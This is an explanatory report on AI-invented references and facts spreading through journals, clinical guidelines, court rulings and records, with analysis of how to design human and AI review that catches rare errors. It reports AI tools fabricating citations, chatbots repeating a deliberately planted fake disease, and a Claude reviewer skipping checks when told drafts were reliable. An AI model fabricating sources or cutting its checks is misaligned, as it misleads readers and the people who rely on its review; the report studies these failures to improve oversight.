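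A second audit suggests the true number is much larger. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in papers from four archives. Some real works are missing from databases, so the researchers measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its pre-ChatGPT level. They estimated that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. For PubMed Central, the estimate for August 2025 alone was 8,140, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. This method can't identify which references are invented, and the estimate would be too high if authors have also started citing more works that the databases lack.

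AI is the most likely cause of most of the increase, because the steepest rise began in mid-2024 and Zhao and colleagues found more missing titles in papers whose wording suggested AI use. But neither audit proves that AI wrote a particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that some could come from deliberate manipulation or from paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

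Peer review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from their first online drafts to journal publication and found that 85.3% of such references remained. Specialists in the technology miss them too. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports invented references in nearly 300 papers from language-technology conferences. Half of those papers came from a single conference in 2025.

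Newer models may invent fewer references. Gubailovsky, in the Russian magazine TechInsider, describes Stanford research in which the newest models almost never invented them. However, Topaz's group tested 26 models and concluded that they remain unreliable at generating biomedical references (*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, 2026). Better models also don't remove the invented references already in print.

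### From a paper to a treatment guideline

A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and often pools their results in a meta-analysis. Committees use these reviews to write guidelines, which doctors use to treat patients. Topaz worries that an invented study could affect everything built on it. Researchers have observed some of these steps, but not all.

| Step | Evidence so far |
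|---|---|
| An invented reference gets into a published paper | Observed thousands of times |
| Other papers repeat the invented reference | Observed in individual cases |
| A systematic review cites an affected paper or repeats its references | Reported, with little public detail |
| A retracted trial changes a review's results, and guidelines use the review | Observed |
| An invented reference changes a guideline's advice | Feared |
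| A patient comes to harm as a result | Feared |

The best evidence on the later steps concerns retracted trials, which journals have withdrawn, usually over problems with the data. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 of them and found 312 in the meta-analyses of 847 systematic reviews. They repeated 3,902 of these meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The direction of the result changed in 8.4% of them, for example from favouring a treatment to favouring the alternative. In 68 reviews, the change altered a conclusion, and 157 guideline documents had used those reviews.

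One of the reviews compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene. The drugs showed no clear difference in the number of egg-bearing follicles when a retracted trial was included, but letrozole produced slightly more when that trial was excluded. A Canadian guideline that drew on the review advised against offering letrozole or similar drugs alone to couples with unexplained infertility. The advice may still be right, since more follicles do not necessarily mean more pregnancies.

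Xu and colleagues conclude that a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that affected at least one review. The researchers found no reviews affected by the other 1,018. A guideline can also cite a distorted review without using the distorted result, as in one of the paper's examples.

Invented references probably do less damage at this stage than retracted trials. A study that does not exist has no results to pool, so reviewers who open every study can't include it by accident. They are more likely to include a real paper that relies on invented references for part of its argument. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that some invented references have already appeared in systematic reviews that inform care, but doesn't name the reviews. Paper-mill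 articles have spread further. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill. The analysis found that guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers.

### Copied notes, court rulings and AI sources

Doctors often begin a note by copying the previous one. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that about half of the text in one large American health system's notes repeated earlier text about the same patient. If an AI scribe invents an allergy in March, the notes for April, May and June may all contain it, each with a new date and signature. It is unclear how often this happens, because the scribe audits did not follow errors into later notes.

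Courts have sometimes relied on invented cases themselves. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce dispute because it relied on two cases that do not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign. Judges' staff can also introduce errors. Two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings in July 2025 and later told a senator that their staff had used AI to help draft them.

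A false statement of law becomes harder to catch once it is in a ruling. A lawyer who looks up the ruling will find a real decision with the right name and page number. She would discover the error only by also checking the cases the judge cited.

AI tools can pick up false information from the web in the same way. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye-related skin condition called bixonimania and put two blog posts and two fake research reports about it online, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*. Within weeks, ChatGPT and Gemini were describing the disease as real, Futurism reports. Three researchers in India then cited the fake reports in a peer-reviewed journal, which retracted their paper after the hoax came to light, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a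 Fake Disease*. The experiment shows that a false claim can pass from the web to chatbots and into journals. But the researchers planted the claim deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often accidental AI errors spread this way.

Some assistants also store facts from one conversation and add them to later ones. If an assistant stores the wrong year-end for a company, every new chat about that company can start with the mistake. Documented cases are hard to find, perhaps because users rarely look at what an assistant has stored. *GhostCite* (2026) also raises the concern that future models will learn invented references from the papers in their training data. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened.

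### Three confirmations or three copies

Careful readers who doubt a claim often look for a second document that supports it. This works well if the two writers checked the claim separately, but agreement means little if one copied the other.

Suppose three documents record that a patient once had a heart attack. To keep the arithmetic simple, imagine 1,000 patients who had one and 1,000 who did not. A clinician who checks a patient's history has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The table counts the patients for whom all three documents record a heart attack.

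| How the documents came about | Had a heart attack | Did not | Chance the documents are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clinicians checked separately | 729 | 1 | 0.1% |
| One checked and two copied | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Either is equally likely | about 815 | about 50 | 6% |

If three clinicians check a claim separately, all three have to make the same mistake for every document to be wrong. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the second and third clinicians copy the first, one mistake is enough, so their documents add no protection. The last row shows the usual situation, because readers rarely know whether a document's author checked a claim or copied it. Even a 50% chance of copying removes most of the benefit of having three documents.

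Researchers copied references long before chatbots existed. Nair describes work by Simkin and Roychowdhury, who found that one misprinted citation appeared 78 times. Some of the people who copied it may have read the paper, but they evidently took the citation details from elsewhere. Tay describes a more recent survey of 97 researchers, in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-made references without checking them.

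Copying can also introduce errors into the tools that people use to check references. According to Information Matters, Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' references, so an invented paper can appear in the results once someone has cited it. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one nonexistent paper with 43 citations there. A checker should therefore open the paper or find it on the journal's website rather than rely on a search result. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so their audit would have missed the most widely copied invented papers.

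### Tracing and correcting an error

When someone notices an error and corrects it in one document, the error usually remains in the original and the other copies. A full correction involves finding where the error began, listing everything that depended on it, correcting each item and telling the people who relied on it.

To find where a claim originated, a checker can sort the documents that contain it by date and compare the earliest with independent evidence, such as a recording, a receipt or the account of the person concerned. The earliest surviving document may itself be a copy. If the claim came from an AI tool, that tool's other output from the same period needs checking too.

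Tracing an error's effects means listing the documents and decisions that depended on it. This requires searching for the claim itself as well as the document's title, because later authors may have reworded the claim or left out the source. The search can be long. Xu and colleagues had to screen 82,398 citations of the retracted trials to find the 847 affected reviews.

Each item that contains the error needs to be corrected. A dated note that gives the old wording and the reason for the change is better than an unexplained edit, because someone with an old copy can then see why the versions differ. Anyone who based a decision on the error should reconsider that decision.

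**Tell those who relied on it.** If someone could come to harm soon, this should happen first.

Suppose a clinic discovers the false aspirin allergy after three months. The doctor first asks the patient about it, because deleting a real allergy could be worse than leaving a false one. The patient has taken aspirin for years without trouble, so the clinic works through its list.

| Item | How it depended on the error | Correction |
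|---|---|---|
| Note of 3 March | The error began here | Add a dated correction |
| Allergy list | A nurse filled it in from the note | Remove the entry and record why |
| Letter to a heart specialist | It repeats the allergy | Phone the specialist, then send a new letter |
| Prescription for clopidogrel | The doctor chose it to avoid aspirin | Review the choice of drug |
| AI summary of the patient's history | It drew on the note | Delete it and make a new one from the corrected record |

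People who did not rely on an error may also deserve to hear about it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six scholars whom a paper had falsely cited, to apologise and tell them that the paper had been retracted. One of them, the Harvard historian Sarah Richardson, suspects that most such references are never discovered.

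### What a retraction leaves behind

When Topaz's team finished its audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with invented references. Some journals are slow to act even when the problem is public. A November 2025 paper in a Springer Nature journal cited a nonexistent article by a co-founder of Retraction Watch, and readers soon pointed out four more references that do not appear to exist. A year later, the journal had still not updated the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Taylor & Francis was quicker, retracting a May 2026 editorial by November after the journal's own editors could not explain its invented references, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026).

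Experts disagree about when invented references justify retracting a paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that one is enough, because authors are responsible for the whole paper and retractions would make others more careful. Topaz would retract a paper only if its conclusions depend on the invented references, and correct it otherwise. His approach seems fairer to someone who made one careless mistake in a background paragraph. But editors would have to work out what each reference supports, and an author who did not check one reference may not have checked the others.

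Later authors often miss a retraction. Of the 847 reviews Xu and colleagues found, 324 appeared after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they used. Corrections are also rare. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction.

Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, examined about 20,500 clinical guidelines and found 107 that cited papers retracted more than five years before. In a sample of 42 citations they checked by hand, no guideline mentioned the retraction, and only two expressed any doubt about the work. AI tools may also miss retractions. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, conclude that users need to check sources independently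 until the tools can screen for retractions.

Exposing an invented case can also make it easier to find. When a judge names the case to condemn it, the name enters a real decision. A lawyer who searches for the case will then find that decision, and has to read it to learn that the case does not exist.

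## Designing a review that catches rare errors

Catching an error in review takes much less work than correcting it once it is in a record, which can mean tracing every document and decision that relied on it. But even a good reviewer can miss errors in a long document.

Suppose an AI-drafted report makes 200 claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. It will contain four errors on average, and a reviewer who catches three errors in four will leave one. Each claim has a 0.5% chance (2% × 25%) of being wrong and getting past her. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

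1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this down to 10%, she would have to catch about 97% of the errors.

A better tool gives her fewer errors to find, but she may also find a smaller share of them.

| Claims that are wrong | Errors per report | Share she catches | Errors left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 75% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 75% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 45% |

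The finished report improves in both lower rows, though by much less in the last. Even if she caught nothing, the better tool would leave one error on average, the same as before. Her review would then be a waste of time, and anyone who relied on her signature would overestimate its value.

### Why people miss rare errors

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in 2005, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. At those rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 of 500 targets when half the images had one, and three of ten when 1% did.

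Very rare targets may be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare as when they were common, but they needed more evidence before reporting a rare one. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect was large but probably overstated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

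People may also stop searching too soon or lose concentration. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when given the chance. A reviewer who can return to a document before signing it may therefore miss fewer errors than one who has to approve each page and move on. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

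A reviewer may also have a good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models someone who checks a draft only for as long as the time is worth spending. In this model, checking stops being worthwhile when the share of drafts with an error falls below

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it)

If an error takes five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, and wastes ten hours if it gets through, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. When 10% of drafts contain an error, the ideal reviewer misses about 8% of the errors. When 2% do, she misses about 42%. If the error rate is below the threshold, she doesn't check at all. A more accurate tool therefore saves her time, but about as many errors get through until they are rare enough that she stops checking.

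The model assumes that the reviewer knows how often the tool is wrong, but few people do. People can also rely on a tool too little. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but still less than its reliability justified.

### From X-rays to documents

A weapon in an X-ray is visible on the screen, but a reviewer can't tell that a date is wrong without looking it up. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* describes earlier experiments in which readers caught spelling mistakes more easily than errors of meaning. Background noise made errors of meaning harder to find but didn't affect how well readers caught spelling mistakes, so reviewers have good reason to ask for a quiet room.

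The closest test of rarity with written material is a study by Sawyer and Hancock, described by Kaspersky, in which 1%, 5% or 20% of a participant's emails had a malicious attachment. People did worse when attacks were rarer, but the study had only 33 participants, all students.

The X-ray results may exaggerate the problem for documents. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that most images contained nothing. Document reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people began to count borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. A reviewer with a very accurate tool might likewise start to object to harmless wording.

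However, readers miss many errors even when they are common. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and 68% did not notice that its results did not support its conclusions. In the study of AI-drafted patient messages that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (2026), Fan and Chang planted 12 errors in a 1,200-word AI report. Students caught 54% of them, and those who had practised on AI drafts over four rounds of report writing caught 61%.

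It is hard to find experiments that vary how often documents contain errors and measure what share of the errors professionals catch. That share is already modest and probably falls when errors are rare, but it is unclear by how much.

### Planting known errors

Many airports use software that adds fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener straight away that the threat was a test. Many countries require this, partly to identify screeners who need more training. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection improved in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit is.

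Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers added extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on them, students found more Ts in the ordinary displays, without a clear rise in false alarms. When students had to look for both T and O, the benefit went mainly to whichever letter appeared more often in the added displays. Adding these displays helped even without feedback, apparently because it made targets seem more common.

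In earlier work, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

An office that plants only invented citations may get reviewers who are good at finding invented citations and little else. It should plant the kinds of error its tool makes, including omissions. The planted errors also need to look natural. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) warn in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that the fictional threats inserted into X-ray images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less useful.

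Planting errors also lets a manager estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a copy of a report, and the reviewer finds 15 of them along with six genuine errors. The reviewer's catch rate is about 75%, so the report probably had 6 ÷ 0.75 = 8 genuine errors, and two are left. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, which would leave between about one and six genuine errors. If the planted errors were easier to spot than the genuine ones, the estimate will be too low.

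The manager should tell staff that some review copies contain planted errors, keep a list of those errors, and make sure the copies never leave the review. Planting errors in a live patient record or a court filing would be reckless.

### Six checks compared

| Check | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer | Conclusions she has good reason to reject | Much of the time the AI would have saved | Mistakes she makes too |
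| Someone opens every source | Invented or misdescribed sources, wrong figures | Several minutes per claim | Omissions, errors in the sources |
| Someone checks a random sample | A high overall error rate | An amount of time the office can choose | Most individual errors |
| A second model reviews the draft | Contradictions, faulty calculations, some misreadings | Little money, plus time spent on false alarms | Many omissions, mistakes that both models make |
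| The model answers the same question repeatedly | Guesses that change each time | Several times the computing | Mistakes it repeats |
| The model declines to answer when unsure | Low-confidence guesses | Correct answers it withholds | Confident mistakes, omissions |

Fan and Chang describe research in which people over-relied on a system's recommendations less when they had to commit to their own answer first. Participants disliked doing this, so an office may need software that hides the AI's answer until the reviewer has entered her own.

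A random sample is best for deciding whether a document needs a full check. If a report has four errors in 200 claims, a sample of 50 will include one on average and leave the other three unchecked.

A second model can catch many errors at low cost. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. Running the general models three times each did not reveal more errors, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

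He did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors, though some of its other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers. In other studies, the share of correct flags varies widely. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of the mistakes planted in AI research papers, and people confirmed 83% of its flags on unaltered papers. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, only 56.5% of the flags on 800 ordinary hospital reports were right, but AI-assisted review was still faster than proofreading by people alone.

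An AI reviewer may also check too little if it is told that the draft is reliable. Lijo had a Claude model check company figures in drafts, 30% of which contained a planted error. When told the true rate, the model let no errors through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the drafts. Adding an instruction to treat the claimed rate as unverified made little difference. The experiment tested only one model and did not test people, but leaving such reassurances out of the prompt takes no extra work.

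Repeated answers can expose guesses. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues published a method called semantic entropy, which OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) introduces. Software asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they are spread. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

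entropy = −Σ p × log p

Entropy measures how much a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If ten answers give five different filing deadlines, the entropy is high and someone should look the deadline up. Ten answers that give the same deadline have an entropy of zero even if that deadline is wrong. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that if a model "makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that".

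Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limitation in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further attempts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting consistent ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many consistent ones. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated questioning will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

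*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding* (Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that needs only two answers. It blocks a model's first answer and measures how readily the model gives a different one. The method uses less computing than earlier ones, but the researchers tested it on short trivia questions. It also needs the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide. A model that keeps giving the same widely repeated wrong answer would presumably pass this test too.

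### Why two checks may be little better than one

Suppose two reviewers each catch 75% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 25% × 25%, or about 6%, of errors will get past both. A report with four errors would then go out with 0.25 errors on average.

Suppose that one error in five is an omission that neither reviewer can detect, because both read only the draft. Each still catches 75% of all errors by finding about 94% of the others. Together they miss just over 20%, or about 0.8 errors per report, so the second reviewer doubles the cost but barely improves the result. Someone who read the original documents and listed what the report had to contain would probably help much more.

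AI reviewers often share blind spots, even when different companies make them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. He calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors]

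With a correlation of 0.391, the nine AI judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. The panel's majority vote was no more accurate than its best single member. People were more independent, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though the study counted the majority human answer as correct, which favours people.

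Litvak's result makes combining models look much better because he counted an error as caught if any system mentioned it. A majority vote would have thrown out errors that only one system noticed. But accepting every comment leaves a lot to read, since the 11 systems he lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates.

How often two models make the same error also depends on the task. Tan and colleagues found that when one model made a consistent error on a factual question, a model from another company consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. A second model is therefore most useful if it comes from a different company and works from the source documents rather than the first model's draft.

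### Checkpoints for long tasks

In a long task, a reviewer who compares each version with the previous one will miss any error that was already there. Suppose a treasurer wants an agent to convert a charity's ledger into euros, sort it by category and write a summary. She could work like this:

1. Save a copy of the original ledger that the agent cannot change. Write down the number of entries and the closing balance from the bank statement, not from the agent's output.
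2. Decide in advance where to stop and check. Good places are after any step that changes every entry, such as the currency conversion, and before anything goes to someone else.
3. At each stop, compare the current version with the original. An ordinary program can match the entries one by one, after allowing for the exchange rate.
4. Start a new session for the next stage, with complete instructions and only the files that have passed the check.
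5. If a check fails, go back to the last verified version and repeat the stage. Asking the agent to repair the damaged file risks adding new errors.

New sessions help only if they start from verified material, because an unchecked file carries its mistakes into each one.

When the treasurer checks the work after each stage, she usually has to repeat only that stage if she finds an error. If she waits until the end, she may have to search every stage for the cause.

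The bank balance is useful because the agent did not produce it. But two wrong entries can cancel out, so the treasurer also needs the entry-by-entry comparison. Measurements of how much this kind of procedure helps are hard to find.

### The dispute over human review

Many organisations respond to AI errors by having a person approve the output, but Marks & Clerk, an intellectual property firm, argues that this is often inadequate. Only review before use can stop a particular false claim from doing harm, but it is the slowest and most expensive kind of oversight, and a tool may produce thousands of pages in the time a lawyer takes to read one. Reviewers also tend to accept what they expect to find. The firm offers no data, but the low rates at which peer reviewers and physicians catch errors support its argument.

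More output can cancel out better accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI makes them easier to write. Even if better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

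Telling people to review carefully doesn't ensure they will. Fan and Chang assigned some students to evaluate AI drafts, and the logs showed that those who tended to depend on AI were more likely to ask it to do the evaluation. Training has limited effects too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a combined analysis of randomised trials in which measures aimed at peer reviewers improved their reviews only slightly.

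The best evidence for human review comes from reviewers who had the source and enough time to use it. In the Home Office's pilot, for example, specialists removed 9% of the asylum summaries before any caseworker saw them. People can also catch some errors that automated checks have difficulty with, such as omissions, and they can phone the client or ask the patient. Someone also has to work out which of an AI checker's flags are right.

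The two sides are partly describing different kinds of review. A busy manager who reads a polished draft and signs it is a weak safeguard. Review works much better when the reviewer has time to check the sources, does so, and knows from tests with planted errors how much she misses. Few offices measure what their reviewers miss, so most can't tell which kind of review they have.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

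The high-risk category includes some systems that help judges research the law or help officials examine asylum claims, but it generally does not include a company's use of a chatbot to draft a report. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. General warnings do little to stop people following wrong answers, so an organisation could make its staff aware of automation bias without making them much better at resisting it.

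### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose an analyst would take 20 hours to write the 200-claim report herself and leave one error in it on average. With AI, she spends an hour producing a draft with four errors. For the table, suppose also that opening every source catches 90% of the errors and takes an extra hour for corrections, while only reading the draft takes two hours and catches 25%.

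| How she works | Total time | Time saved | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it herself | 20 h | | 1 |
| Reads the AI draft | 3 h | 17 h | 3 |
| Checks every claim, 5 minutes each | 18 h 40 min | 1 h 20 min | 0.4 |
| Checks every claim, 6 minutes each | 22 h | −2 h | 0.4 |
| Checks every claim, 2 minutes each | 8 h 40 min | 11 h 20 min | 0.4 |

The AI draft stops saving time once each claim takes more than 5.4 minutes to check. At six minutes per claim, using the draft adds two hours to her work, though she may still want it because the finished report has fewer errors. If the tool linked each claim to the exact passage that supports it and cut the check to two minutes, she would save more than half her time. A tool whose output is easier to check can therefore be a better choice than a slightly more accurate one.

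Reading the draft without checking it saves the most time but can leave more errors. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors, which gives the time lost per error at which the tool stops being worthwhile. Here the analyst saves 17 hours and leaves two more errors than she would have made herself, so the limit is 8.5 hours per error. If a typical mistake takes ten minutes to correct later, she should read the draft without checking it. If it could lose a client, she should check the sources or write the report herself.

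Lijo applies the same method to the Boston Consulting Group experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task beyond its ability. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some prompting training took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave an average of 0.245 more wrong answers per task, so using AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

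Checking time also limits how much a better model can help. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, an expert took 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Lijo calculates that if someone still reviewed every output, even an instant, always-correct model could make this process only about 3.7 times faster. People are strongly tempted to skip the review because the person who saves those 109 minutes is often not the one harmed by a missed error.
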